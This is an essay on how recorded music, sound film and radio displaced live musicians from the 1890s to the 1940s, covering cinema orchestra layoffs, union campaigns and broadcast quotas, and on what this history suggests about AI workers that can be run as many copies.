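# What recorded music's displacement of live performers suggests about AI workers that can be copied

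## Copying a performance and copying a worker

Sound recording, broadcasting and sound film turned music from something people had to perform on the spot into something firms could make once and sell many times. Since Thomas Edison's phonograph went on public show in 1878, records, radio, film soundtracks and streaming have taken over much of the listening that once kept live players in work. A few performers reached audiences of millions, but many others lost jobs, and musicians' unions responded with strikes, levies on records and limits on how broadcasters could use them. Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to this history because a company can train an AI system to do paid work once and then run copies of it in thousands of places at the same time. How well the musicians' experience applies to other workers depends first on what a copy contains.

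### The cost of the first copy and of the next one

Before recording, every hour of music people heard took at least an hour of somebody's playing. The economist William Baumol built a theory of the arts' money troubles on this fact. The Eastman School of Music's *Why we won't die of Baumol's Disease* quotes an interview in which he gave his standard example, a Haydn symphony. Thirty players performing for half an hour put in 15 hours of labour, the same as at the end of the eighteenth century. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* reprints an earlier passage in which Baumol and William Bowen made the same point with a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which still took about three hours of labour. Musicians could reach more listeners at once in a bigger hall, but they had to play again for listeners in another town.

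The phonograph did not change this straight away, because in 1890 record companies had no good way to duplicate a wax cylinder. Tim Brooks, in *George W. Johnson, the First Black Recording Star*, describes how Johnson recorded his laughing and whistling songs, which were probably the best-selling American records of the decade. Johnson sang into three or four recording machines at once and had to sing the song again for each new batch of cylinders until the company had enough stock. Jas Obrecht, in *George W. Johnson*, puts his fee at twenty cents a performance and cites a 1906 trade paper that credited him with 56 performances of one song in a day. If four machines ran each time, he made 224 cylinders that day and earned $11.20, or five cents a cylinder.

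Thomas Bårdsen's *The Revolution of Duplicated Music* (2024) describes the pantograph, a machine in which one stylus traced the groove of a master cylinder while a hinged lever drove another stylus to cut the same groove into a blank. American firms began mass production with it as early as 1891. A master wore out after 25 to 100 copies, so singers still had to come back to record new ones, but much less often. The French firm Pathé Frères made more than two million mechanical copies between January 1900 and August 1902. Its contract with Luis Casarès, who designed the copying system, set a payment of 100,000 francs for two million cylinders, or five centimes each. In 1902 Edison's company introduced moulding, in which workers made a metal mould from a wax master and formed new cylinders inside it (UC Santa Barbara Library, *Edison Gold-Moulded Cylinders (1902–1912)*).

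Economists call the cost of making the first copy the fixed cost, and the cost of each further copy or use the marginal cost. In 1890 Johnson's singing was a marginal cost, because a bigger order required more singing. Once a company owned a durable master, his singing became a fixed cost, and a bigger order required only more wax. Brooks writes that when each of the major companies had a suitable master "they didn't need him any more", and that his income dropped steeply. Duplication was probably not the only cause, since by then his recordings of the songs had been on sale for a dozen years and white singers were selling their own versions. Companies also called Johnson back for occasional remakes. Still, he had earned his living by repeating his performances, and moulding copies from a master replaced that work.

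Duplication does not remove the cost of making something new. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, points out that a record company cannot treat the recording session as a one-off expense, because every new title needs another session. He calls these outlays "repeatedly sunk costs". A firm that charged only what its records cost to press would never recover the cost of the session, so records have to sell above marginal cost. That margin attracts pirates, who pay for the pressing but not the session. Much of the later dispute over recorded music is about who may collect the margin.

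### Replacement and expansion

Cheap copies push employment in two opposite directions. One is the replacement effect, the loss of work when a copy takes the place of local performers. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, before the phonograph a town's own singing star might be the best its people would ever hear, but afterwards they could listen to Enrico Caruso. Baumol argues that the mass media dried up demand for second-tier live performance. His examples are the death of vaudeville, the touring variety theatre that once ran across the United States, and the decline of music-making in middle-class homes. He offers no counts and calls his account impressionistic. The decline of music-making at home was a loss, but it isn't displacement in the sense used here, which is the loss of paid work.

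The expansion effect works in the opposite direction. When music gets cheaper, people listen to more of it and want more kinds, and every new recording needs somebody to play. The expansion also creates new kinds of work. According to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, the player piano, which read a tune from holes in a paper roll, created jobs for people who recorded performances and punched the rolls, without putting concert pianists or piano teachers out of work.

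A hypothetical example shows how much recording would have to expand to make up for the jobs it replaces. Suppose that 1,000 towns each employ a band of 15 players, for 15,000 jobs in total. Then one orchestra of 50 makes recordings good enough that every town drops its band, and employment falls to 50. To bring it back to 15,000, listeners would have to support 300 such orchestras, all making different recordings. In general, if *T* towns each employed *m* players and a recording orchestra has *k* players, it takes *T* × *m* ÷ *k* orchestras to restore the old level of employment.

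To make the condition clearer, suppose every player earns $100 a week, before and after, and the towns split the orchestras' wages equally.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Players in work | Players' wages, per town per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 town bands of 15 | 15,000 | $1,500 |
| 1 recording orchestra of 50 | 50 | $5 |
| 30 recording orchestras | 1,500 | $150 |
| 150 recording orchestras | 7,500 | $750 |
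| 300 recording orchestras | 15,000 | $1,500 |

With one orchestra, a town gets its music for a three-hundredth of what it used to pay in wages. Employment recovers fully only if the town spends all of that saving on more recordings. In practice it would have to spend even more, because the record factory, the shop and the gramophone maker take a share before the players do. Jobs can therefore fall sharply even when listening rises sharply. In the row with 30 orchestras, people have thirty times as much recorded music to choose from as with one, but nine in ten players are still out of work.

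The example overstates the job losses, because replacement is rarely total. If 200 of the towns kept their bands, 3,000 players would stay in work and 240 orchestras would be enough to employ the rest. But it also understates how hard it would be to create and fill the new jobs. Old recordings stay on sale, so the 300 orchestras must keep finding buyers for new work against a growing stock of old work. The new jobs also wouldn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones, since a cornet player with a family in a small town may be unable to move to a recording centre to join an orchestra.

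Economists who study automation describe a similar pair of opposing forces. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) contrasts a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from workers, with a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks bring workers back in. The roll-punchers are an example of reinstatement, whereas the 300 orchestras reflect greater demand for the same work. Neither new tasks nor greater demand will necessarily offset displacement. According to the paper, automation can reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity. Its breakdown of American data attributes the slower job growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

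### Finished work and the ability to do new work

A record is a copy of one finished performance. A café owner who has a record of a waltz and wants a tango needs another record, and somebody has to have played the tango for it. Another running instance of an AI model is a copy of an ability to do new work on request, because it can take instructions that nobody gave the first instance and produce something new. Scientific American calls the player piano the closest historical parallel to AI music. The parallel is good from the customer's side, since both give polished music to people with no training. It is weaker on the supply side, because a piano roll replays what somebody has already put on it, while song generators such as Suno make new songs from written prompts.

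Copying an ability has no real precedent among human workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, observes that a trained model can be deployed again without being retrained, whereas each new human expert has to be educated. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) draws the same contrast with immigration and offshoring, which add workers one at a time. Once an AI system has knowledge, that knowledge is available on any hardware that can run the system. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that copies its best engineers with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact, then copies whole teams that have worked well together, and spreads the cost of training over thousands of instances. He gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

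Copying also matters less where a person stays in charge of each job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* distinguishes AI "co-pilots", which help a person solve problems, from "co-workers", which do production work independently. A copyable AI worker, meaning a system that does tasks a person would be paid for and runs in many instances at once, is a co-worker in this sense.

In some ways, the economics of AI workers look like those of recorded music. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) describes digital labour as non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and excludable, meaning the owner can keep out people who do not pay. Both are true of a recorded song. The paper puts the cost of serving an extra user near zero, though every instance needs computing hardware and electricity while it works. As with Caruso and the local star, a supplier who does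 well in one place can suddenly be available everywhere. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that one successful AI agent could take many jobs at once, and that clients might then stop trying the alternatives.

In the invented example, expansion restores employment because the only way to get a new recording is to hire 50 people. Copying a performance never removed that need, but copying an ability might, so the comparison with AI is incomplete. Suppose demand grows until it supports 300 orchestras' worth of different music, but AI systems supply 280 of the 300. Human employment is then 20 times 50, or 1,000, although the public buys just as much new music as in the case where all 15,000 jobs came back.

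*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* gives a popular argument for optimism, suggesting that cheap AI agents could raise the demand for labour, just as more efficient use of coal led nineteenth-century industry to burn more coal. But coal was itself what had become cheaper to use, so the matching prediction is that people will want much more AI labour. Whether they also want more human labour depends on how many tasks in the enlarged total still need a person.

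*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against assuming that an AI instance reproduces an expert's judgment or experience. Useful work may also depend on local information, special tools and permissions, and instances of one model may share the same faults, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much they can do. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists more than a century after the invention of a machine that could replace them, because listeners prefer a person at the keyboard. It adds that recordings have been the more serious competitor for live musicians. The history of music can therefore show how employers, audiences and unions behaved when further copies became cheap, but it can't be used to predict how many of the 300 orchestras will still have human players.

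### Jobs, pay and control of the copies

Three questions apply to every case, from cinema orchestras to synthetic actors:

- What happened to the number of jobs?
- What happened to pay, both its level and its distribution among performers?
- Who controlled the copies, and who received the money from them?

The number of jobs can recover fully while income becomes concentrated among a few players. In the earlier example of 300 orchestras, suppose all 15,000 players are back in work and weekly wages still total $1.5 million. If the ten most famous orchestras take half of it, their 500 members earn $1,500 a week each and the other 14,500 players earn about $52. Economists call this the superstar effect, in which income shifts towards the best performers when technology lets each of them serve a much larger market.

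Control over copying can decide who benefits before any bargaining starts. Johnson received a fee for each session and no royalties, so he earned nothing more from a master that sold for years. Many performers of the 1890s may not have known how much there was to bargain over. Bårdsen reports that companies hid their duplicating plants, apparently from recording artists as well as the public, and that American court documents of 1898 show firms knowingly selling duplicates under the label "original". It is easy to tell whose work is on a record, but an AI model may owe its ability to the work of a very large number of people, none of whom can point to a particular session where they produced it.

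## Cinema orchestras under silent and sound film

American musicians first worried about machines that played copied music at home. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that player pianos and phonographs would make children "indifferent to practice" and erode amateur musicianship. Scientific American describes a legal dispute from the same years over who could collect money from the copies. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was part of a machine and not a copy under copyright law, so the roll maker owed nothing for the tune. Congress changed the law a year later to require royalties on rolls and records. The royalties went to the owners of the composition, and the pianist who had recorded the roll had no claim to them.

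Sousa was thinking mainly of amateurs. The early record business seems to have done professional players little harm, and Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American musicians' union, judges that it helped them. Leiter argues that people who bought a phonograph came to know more music and then wanted to hear it live, which more than made up for the work lost when records replaced bands at parties, but gives no counts to support this. One reason for the lack of harm may be that companies could not record orchestras until 1913, so most early discs were of singers. Another is that cinemas were hiring. Izod, in *Screen Tests*, suggests this for Britain, where cinemas hired musicians as music-hall audiences shrank and the Musicians' Union showed little concern about the gramophone as late as the mid-1920s.

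### Silent film and the growth of theatre work

A film, like a record, is a copy of a performance. *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment* (Bakker, 2012) describes film as turning a labour-intensive service into a non-rival commodity, since one comedian's performance could be shown in any number of halls at once. But until the late 1920s, the copy had no sound. Exhibitors first tried to show films without music, but added it because audiences missed the glamour of the theatre, according to the International Musician (1931), the journal of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main union of instrumental musicians in the United States and Canada. The acting in a film was therefore a fixed cost, but the music was still a marginal cost, because every cinema had to hire its own players and pay them each week.

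According to Leiter, before cinemas, most theatre work for American musicians came from about 200 orchestras averaging eight men each, or roughly 1,600 jobs. Cinemas spread quickly after 1910, and for a time many towns could not find enough players, especially organists. Managers such as Samuel "Roxy" Rothafel hired orchestras of almost symphonic size. By 1926, 22,000 musicians worked in theatre pits, about ten times as many as before films. They made up nearly a fifth of the AFM's members and held the steadiest jobs in the trade.

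*Workers' Rights and Performing Rights* (Davison, 2012) reports that only 460 musicians in England and Wales described themselves as working in picture theatres in 1911. By 1928 cinemas provided 75 to 80 per cent of paid musical work in Britain, or at least 16,000 full-time jobs. The Cinema House in Glasgow opened in 1911 with a trio in the evenings. After rebuilding more than doubled its seats, it had a quintet as well as a larger orchestra, and by September 1926 the musicians cost £97 5s. a week, almost a quarter of the cinema's running costs. Owners paid because a good cinema could not do without an orchestra, but the expense also gave them good reason to consider offers to supply the music by machine.

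### The theatre owner's sum

In 1926 Warner Brothers showed New York audiences the Vitaphone, which played a phonograph disc in time with the film. The following year Fox demonstrated Movietone, which stored the sound on the film itself. With either system, a recording of one studio orchestra could accompany a film in every theatre that showed it.

Leiter gives the prices an owner had to compare. An orchestra of 15 players at an average of $60 a week cost $900 a week, or $46,800 a year, before the conductor's salary. Sound equipment for a theatre of 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost between $13,500 and $15,000. Dividing the price of the equipment by the weekly saving gives the time it took to pay for itself:

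- $13,500 ÷ $900 = 15 weeks
- $15,000 ÷ $900 = 16.7 weeks

Running costs, such as projectionists' wages, made the payback somewhat slower. In the five first-class downtown cinemas in Washington, D.C., the total weekly pay of projectionists and their assistants rose with the change to sound from about $1,200 to $1,700, an increase of $100 per cinema (US Bureau of Labor Statistics 1931). If the saving was $800 a week instead of $900, the equipment paid for itself in 17 to 19 weeks. An owner who dismissed the orchestra at the start of September would have recovered the money by the middle of January.

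Small cinemas fared much worse in the change to sound. Equipment for a house of 750 to 1,250 seats cost $9,000, so an owner who had paid four players $60 a week each needed 37.5 weeks to recover the cost from saved wages. An owner with a single pianist at $40 a week would have needed 225 weeks, more than four years, if the equipment cost as much. Some of Washington's smaller theatres could not afford sound equipment and closed.

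Union contracts delayed the dismissals because many ran for several years. Some theatres paid the union to release them from their contracts. *Labor Troubles*, a chapter of film history, reports that the Grand Central theatre in St. Louis first paid its musicians seven weeks' salary for not playing. It later kept seven musicians on a full week's pay to play for two or three minutes between sound films. In August 1928, with about half of the AFM's 300 contracts renegotiated, the union's president, Joseph Weber, put the loss at only about 350 jobs nationally. By the end of that year, as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work.

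*The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a government estimate from August 1931 that 9,885 theatre musicians lost their jobs in the two years when sound spread fastest, about half of the 20,000 employed in 1928. In New York City the number employed fell from 3,200 to 1,500. The other figures in this table come from Leiter, and the 1950 payroll is that year's earnings divided by 52.

| Year | Musicians working in US theatres | Total weekly pay |
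|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | not given |
| 1928 | about 20,000 | not given |
| 1929 | over 19,000 | almost $1,000,000 |
| 1930 | under 14,000 | under $700,000 |
| 1934 | 4,100 | not given |
| 1950 | 4,085 | about $136,000 |

Average pay hardly changed at first, going from a little over $50 a week in 1929 to about $50 in 1930, so owners saved money by dismissing players rather than cutting their pay. The 1950 figure overstates how many musicians still worked in cinemas, because most of those counted played for drama, musicals, opera, ballet or burlesque. Only 1,635 were organists or worked in vaudeville and in programmes combining a film with a stage show. Musicians had once played in 4,000 American cinemas, but in 1950 only 458 theatres employed any, and 57 of those employed them all year round.

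### Where the displaced musicians went

A sound film still needed an orchestra, but only once, for the recording. Leiter puts the new studio work at about 200 jobs paying $500 a week, and Weber estimated in 1930 that the studios used about 250 players. At the lower figure, the studio payroll was $100,000 a week. Between 1929 and 1930, the theatre payroll fell by roughly $300,000 a week and the number of theatre players fell by about 5,000. The studios thus made up a third of the lost wages but only 4 per cent of the lost jobs. By 1934, theatres had cut about 15,000 jobs since 1929, and the studio jobs equalled little more than 1 per cent of that number.

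A studio player earned about ten times as much as a pit player. This is an example of the superstar effect, although hardly anyone in the audience knew the studio players' names.

Few pit players could get this work. The studios took only the best musicians, and Leiter judged that the average theatre player was not equipped for it. Hundreds travelled to Los Angeles anyway, but almost all went home disappointed, many on borrowed money. Weber gave the union's Los Angeles branch special authority to keep newcomers out of film work. Symphony orchestras could not absorb the theatre players either. Their managers had struggled to tempt good players out of the theatres in 1926, but by 1929 there were 20 applicants for every vacancy.

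The Washington study gives a closer view, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to trace the people who had lost their jobs. Sound cost 121 of the city's 193 regular cinema musicians their places. The three largest downtown houses, which also staged vaudeville, kept 61 of the 72 who remained. In the segregated cinemas for Black audiences only 2 of 23 musicians stayed on. The follow-up covered 101 white musicians, about a year after their dismissal in October 1930:

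| What they were doing | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| No work, supported by family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Not traced | 8 |

Not all of the 11 full-time jobs were a net gain for musicians, since some hotels and restaurants had dismissed their own players to hire better ones from the cinemas. Those who left music often took a large cut in pay. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher for $10, plus $15 for doing the theatre's advertising. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store. The people who adjusted best already had another occupation. One man had been studying law while he played and was working as a lawyer within a week. A pianist's advertising business grew by more than half once he stopped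 playing. Others were in their fifties and knew no other trade. In the entertainment business, only radio was hiring more musicians.

Projectionists did better out of sound at first. In Washington, the change made 34 assistants full operators, raising their weekly pay from about $15 to between $40 and $85. Musicians did not share in these gains because the unions had no arrangement for moving people from the pit to the projection booth. The projectionists' gains shrank as the equipment became easier to run. When contracts began to expire in 1930, according to *Labor Troubles*, New York's operators accepted a 25 per cent pay cut over two years.

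Over a longer period, film raised its workers' wages. *Structural change and the growth contribution of services*, a study of American entertainment from 1900 to 1938, finds that real wages rose twice as fast as the national average, while surviving live entertainment paid less.

### How much the Depression contributed

The slump that began in 1929 overlaps with the steepest fall in theatre jobs, so it could account for part of the loss. But cinemas had plenty of customers when they began to dismiss their orchestras. Fox's general manager said in July 1929 that film theatres were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before. *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York musicians' union magazine *Allegro*, puts weekly attendance at 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930.

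The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose Washington for its study because it believed the Depression had affected that city less than any other of its size. Yet 63 per cent of musicians there lost their jobs, compared with about half nationally. If the slump had been the main cause, Washington's rate should have been lower than the national one. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because all of Washington's cinemas had converted to sound by the middle of 1930, while some elsewhere had not, and the city's musicians were dismissed together under a new contract in October 1930, when the slump was already a year old.

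British evidence also suggests that sound film put cinema musicians out of work, but it separates this effect less well from that of the slump. Izod gives figures from the Glasgow branch of the Musicians' Union. In September 1929 Scotland had 14 cinemas with sound and 70 unemployed musicians. A year later all but 27 cinemas had converted, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. The slump was also spreading during those twelve months.

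The Minister of Labour said she could not tell how many musicians had lost their work to talking films. Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, lists 3,417 musicians registered as wholly unemployed in Great Britain in October 1930, and Hansard (1931) lists 4,478 in June 1931. These totals are low compared with the 16,000 cinema jobs of 1928. Some musicians had probably found other work, and some had little reason to register because unemployment insurance did not cover those earning more than £250 a year (Hansard, 1929).

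American theatres employed no more musicians in 1950 than in 1934, which is the best evidence against the Depression as the main cause of the job losses. Jobs lost only to a slump should return when business recovers. The Depression did make it much harder for displaced musicians to find other work. AFM membership fell by about 45,000 between 1929 and 1934, three times the number of theatre jobs lost in those years. Membership is a rough guide, since many members played only part-time, but a fall that large means that musicians outside the theatres were struggling too.

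### Why film actors fared better

The change to sound ended many more film actors' careers than usual, among minor actors as well as stars. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, studied nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940 to test the familiar story that sound ruined silent stars with the wrong voices. Hanssen used a hazard rate, which here is the chance that a working actor would drop out of films in a given period. Compared with the transition, the rate was 30 to 50 per cent lower in the silent era but only 10 per cent lower in the sound era that followed.

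Suppose, for illustration, that one working actor in five dropped out in each year of the transition. Those percentages would then imply a yearly rate of 10 to 14 per cent under silent film and 18 per cent in the later sound era. If each rate had held steady, the average career would have lasted seven to ten years under silent film, five during the transition and about five and a half afterwards. Acting in films became permanently less secure. Yet Hanssen also finds that the total number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound increased the demand for films.

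Musicians had no such recovery, because they and the actors were paid for different things. Film had copied actors' performances from the start, so by 1926 an actor already gave one performance per film, however many theatres showed it. Sound changed which actors the studios wanted, and Equity, the stage actors' union, counted 2,800 newcomers to the talkies, but each new film still needed a cast. Pit musicians were paid by the week to play in each theatre, and sound made them unnecessary. After that, extra showings of a film brought players no extra work. At the rate of 200 players for the whole industry, Hollywood would have had to make 75 times as much recorded music to create 15,000 jobs.

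The same distinction explains who else gained and lost. Singers, dancers and comedians who performed live between films lost their places along with the orchestra. At a convention in June 1929, 20 of the 22 managers of local theatre companies present complained that talking pictures were destroying their business. Hanssen's total covers only film casts, so it leaves out stage actors who lost work to talking pictures. But songwriters had always written a tune once and sold it many times, and studios now competed for them. George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from Fox for the songs of one film.

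Film extras are an exception. They worked once per film like other actors, but early sound films had small casts and few crowd scenes. Extras as a group earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927, according to *Labor Troubles*. Work on the first copy is safe only while producers still want that kind of work.

### Strikes, advertisements and pickets

Local branches of the union struck first. Between 1927 and 1929 musicians walked out or picketed in St. Louis, Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and elsewhere. The strikes won some short periods of pay without work but did not stop the dismissals. Once a theatre had sound, a musicians' strike could not close it, although a projectionists' strike still could because nobody else could run the film. Weber admitted in 1931 that the union had lost its power to strike successfully.

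The industry still needed musicians in the recording studio. The St. Louis branch and several others wanted the AFM to forbid its members to record for films, because they thought a ban would end sound pictures and bring back the theatre jobs. James Petrillo, head of the Chicago branch, was already arguing that musicians were making the device that replaced them. But the AFM's conventions of 1928 and 1929 rejected a ban. Weber believed that no union could permanently block a new technology, and he feared that the studios would offer guaranteed salaries to players who left the union.

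Leiter's figures suggest the fear was reasonable. At double pay, 200 studio players would have cost $10.4 million a year. The theatre payroll that sound made unnecessary was about $50 million a year in 1929, so the industry as a whole could have afforded the double pay, though nobody found out whether the players would have accepted it. The union was also divided, since its Los Angeles branch expected studio work, and one of its officials said talking pictures would eventually prove "a boon to musicians".

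New York's branch, Local 802, discussed another approach in 1929. A committee of ten proposed raising the price of recorded music by 25 per cent, collecting royalties on talking pictures, and putting the proceeds into a relief fund for musicians. The plan would have left the machines in place and taken a share of the money they saved. The AFM did not pursue it at the time.

Weber chose to appeal to the public instead. Late in 1929 the union began buying advertisements against "canned music", eventually in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time's *Weber v. Robots* describes one that showed a robot brutally plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The campaign argued that mechanical music debased the art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. In 1930 the union set up the Music Defense League, which more than three million people joined by signing and mailing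 a printed coupon.

The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years, enough to employ about 320 players for a year at $60 a week. Employment still fell to 4,100. Leiter thinks the campaign may have slowed the loss of theatre jobs, but he gives no evidence that separates its effect from that of contracts still in force.

Signing a coupon was free and did not commit anyone to stay away from sound films. A New York newspaper asked six people about cinema orchestras and five said they wanted them back, but an owner would bring one back only if it sold enough extra tickets. At an assumed ticket price of 50 cents, an orchestra that cost $900 a week had to bring in 1,800 more customers every week. The advertisements also compared live music with recorded music, but many customers were paying to hear the actors talk, which an orchestra could not offer.

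The union's other efforts did little better. More than 120 cities held a Living Music Day, when bands played in shops at no charge to the merchants, but very few branches repeated it. At the government's request, theatres tried replacing each regular player with an unemployed one every fourth week. Employers disliked the disruption, regular players disliked giving up work, and the scheme ended in 1934. In Britain, the Musicians' Union asked in 1928 for a guarantee that cinemas would keep at least a third of their players, according to a London report in the Waipawa Mail (1928), a New Zealand newspaper. By 1931 the union was losing members and dismissing some of its organisers, and managers were using the surplus of players to push wages down.

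In 1936 Local 802 turned to direct pressure on the theatres. Nearly 5,000 people attended a meeting at the Manhattan Opera House, and the branch called for a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas without musicians. According to Allegro, the branch printed 50,000 buttons and distributed 10,000 placards for shop windows. It later concentrated on the RKO chain, which ran 28 houses in the city, and 200 members staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace. But sound film was ten years old by then, and these theatres had no orchestras left to withdraw. The pickets could succeed only by keeping customers away, and audiences kept buying tickets. The AFM's 1937 convention would not support the campaign. On 8 July the branch's board voted to end it, because the branch had already spent heavily on strike pay and relief and the board thought continuing would bankrupt it.

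## Limits on playing records in American and British broadcasting

Unlike the cinemas, radio still employed orchestras in 1937. The big American networks broadcast live bands every night, and a musicians' strike could take those programmes off the air. The AFM used that threat to make stations that played records employ musicians as well. In Britain the Musicians' Union backed a stricter measure, a cap on the hours of records that the BBC could play. The American agreements lasted two years, while the British cap lasted about fifty. Much of the difference came from copyright law, which let British record companies, but not American ones, control the public playing of their records.

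### Who controlled a record after its sale

In the early 1920s American musicians played on the radio for free because they valued the publicity. Union branches soon set pay scales, and stations found they could fill the same airtime with records. Some stations let listeners believe the band was in the studio. From August 1927 federal regulators required stations to tell listeners whenever they played a record (Wald, *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*), but did not limit how many records they could play.

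Bandleaders tried to stop radio stations from playing their records by putting a notice on the label. Fred Waring's 1932 records carried the words "Not licensed for radio broadcast", and when the Philadelphia station WDAS played them in 1935, Waring sued. The station had paid 75 cents for a record by an orchestra that charged $13,500 a week to appear in person. In 1937 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Stern, upheld an order against the station. The court treated Waring's interpretation of a tune as an artistic work in its own right.

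Another bandleader, Paul Whiteman, had less success in New York. In the Southern District of New York's *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1939), he complained that broadcasts of his records forced him to compete with himself. The trial judge ruled against the station, but Judge Learned Hand reversed the ruling in the Second Circuit's *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Hand was willing to assume that a conductor owned a performance much as an author owns an unpublished manuscript. But he reasoned that this ownership was only a power to stop other people from making copies, and the station had made none. It had bought and played discs that Whiteman and RCA produced for sale. Hand held that any property Whiteman had in the performance ended when the discs went on sale, and that a printed notice could not bind a buyer who owned the disc outright. If performers deserved a remedy, Congress would have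 to provide it, and Hand guessed that Congress would refuse.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. Pennsylvania kept its opposite rule, but Hand would not enforce it, because any court order keeping a broadcast out of Pennsylvania would also have silenced it elsewhere. North Carolina, South Carolina and Florida passed laws abolishing any such rights. Leiter describes a proposal to get round the ruling by leasing records instead of selling them. Companies already leased transcriptions, the discs they made specially for radio, and so kept control over their use.

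English law had taken the opposite position in August 1933, when the Gramophone Company, a subsidiary of EMI, won a suit against Cawardine's Café in Bristol for playing its records to customers. From then on, anyone who played a record in public needed a licence. *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) recounts that the record companies set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) in May 1934 to sell those licences. Because the right belonged to the companies, British musicians had no more legal control over their records than Whiteman did, but the companies still needed musicians to make records.

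### Quotas for American stations

In 1937 Weber complained that barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial stations employed musicians, and that those stations provided fewer than 800 full-time jobs. The other stations got their music from records or from a network, which sent the same programme to all its affiliates. Petrillo's Chicago branch had already forbidden its members to record without permission, and the AFM's convention that June told Weber to act too. He called in the broadcasters and record companies and threatened a national radio strike and a halt to recording.

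After 14 weeks of talks, the broadcasters agreed to spend more on staff musicians for two years:

- The networks and their affiliates, which had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, added $2 million. A quarter of the increase was for the networks' own key stations.
- Under a separate agreement in 1938, independent stations undertook to spend 5.5 per cent of their 1937 sales of airtime above $15,000. Stations with an income of $20,000 or less were exempt.

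The obligation was light for a small station. A station that had sold $50,000 of airtime owed 5.5 per cent of $35,000, which was $1,925 a year, or about $37 a week. Cinemas had paid $60 a week for a full-time player, and a station owed that much only if it sold about $71,700 of airtime a year. At that rate, the extra $2 million from the networks and affiliates would have paid about 640 players, far fewer than the theatres had dismissed.

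The agreements did lead stations to hire musicians. Wald reports that 131 affiliates had hired their first staff orchestras by May 1938, and another 77 had enlarged theirs or raised wages. The 77 that already had orchestras are alone more than a tenth of 600 stations, so Weber had probably understated how many stations employed musicians before the deal.

In November 1939 the Justice Department's antitrust division declared that agreements forcing employers to hire "useless" or "unnecessary" workers broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraint of trade. The affiliates refused to renew their agreements with the union, which lapsed in 1940. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated broadcasting, said it would act against the union if the union tried to enforce hiring.

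Petrillo became the AFM's president that June and sought quotas from one station at a time. To press a network affiliate, the union first barred famous bands from the network's programmes, then withdrew the network's studio musicians, and finally threatened a strike that would stop the sponsored shows. Leiter says the union won every case against a network station that it seriously pursued. KSTP in St. Paul signed only after an 11-month strike, which began in 1944 and which the union continued in defiance of government orders. Independent stations were much harder to move because they relied mainly on records, which they could keep playing during a strike.

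### Standbys, school orchestras and the Lea Act

The union also controlled who could play on the air. A station that broadcast amateurs, non-union players or a visiting band often had to hire standbys, union musicians who were paid while others performed, whether or not they were present themselves. When a naval band played at a graduation ceremony at the Great Lakes training station in 1942, the union required a standby band. Major Edward Bowes, whose radio show featured amateurs, paid the union an average of $150 a week in standby fees.

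The union's practice of blocking broadcasts by children did it the most harm. NBC had broadcast concerts from the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, every summer since 1930. In July 1942, just before the first concert, Petrillo ordered the network to cancel the series, which kept an orchestra of 160 boys and girls off the air. The union argued that radio has a fixed number of hours, so each hour given to amateurs is an hour lost to professionals. That is true only if the station would otherwise have hired extra players. NBC hired nobody and gave the time to its studio orchestra, which it was already paying, and other stations could have played a record.

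The ban also forced the Cincinnati Conservatory and the Eastman School off the air, and newspapers and music schools across the country attacked it. The outcry had died down by 1944, when Petrillo boasted to the union's members that no school orchestra had played on the networks in 1943 and that none would without the AFM's permission. Joseph Maddy, the camp's president, sent the boast to a Senate committee. The Senate passed a mild bill to protect educational broadcasts, and the House of Representatives expanded it into a general attack on the union's methods.

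President Truman signed the Lea Act in April 1946. The act made it a crime to force a broadcaster to employ more people than it needed, pay for services that nobody performed, pay a charge for using records, or drop a non-commercial educational programme. Offenders faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

Petrillo tested the law at once. The union asked WAAF, a Chicago station that employed three musicians, to hire three more. When it refused, Petrillo called its musicians out on strike and posted a picket. A district judge struck the law down that December, partly because it restricted peaceful picketing, which he treated as a form of speech. On 23 June 1947 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three in *United States v. Petrillo*. Petrillo still escaped punishment, because the district judge ruled early in 1948 that the government had not proved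 coercion. The government's lawyers had told the court that a switchboard operator and another office worker were doing the strikers' jobs, which, if true, means the strike could hardly have hurt the station.

The AFM stopped collecting standby fees from radio. In September 1947 it let school orchestras back on the networks under an agreement with teachers' organisations, though it continued to boycott Interlochen. Early in 1948 it stopped pressing the networks to make their affiliates hire musicians, which had been its most effective method.

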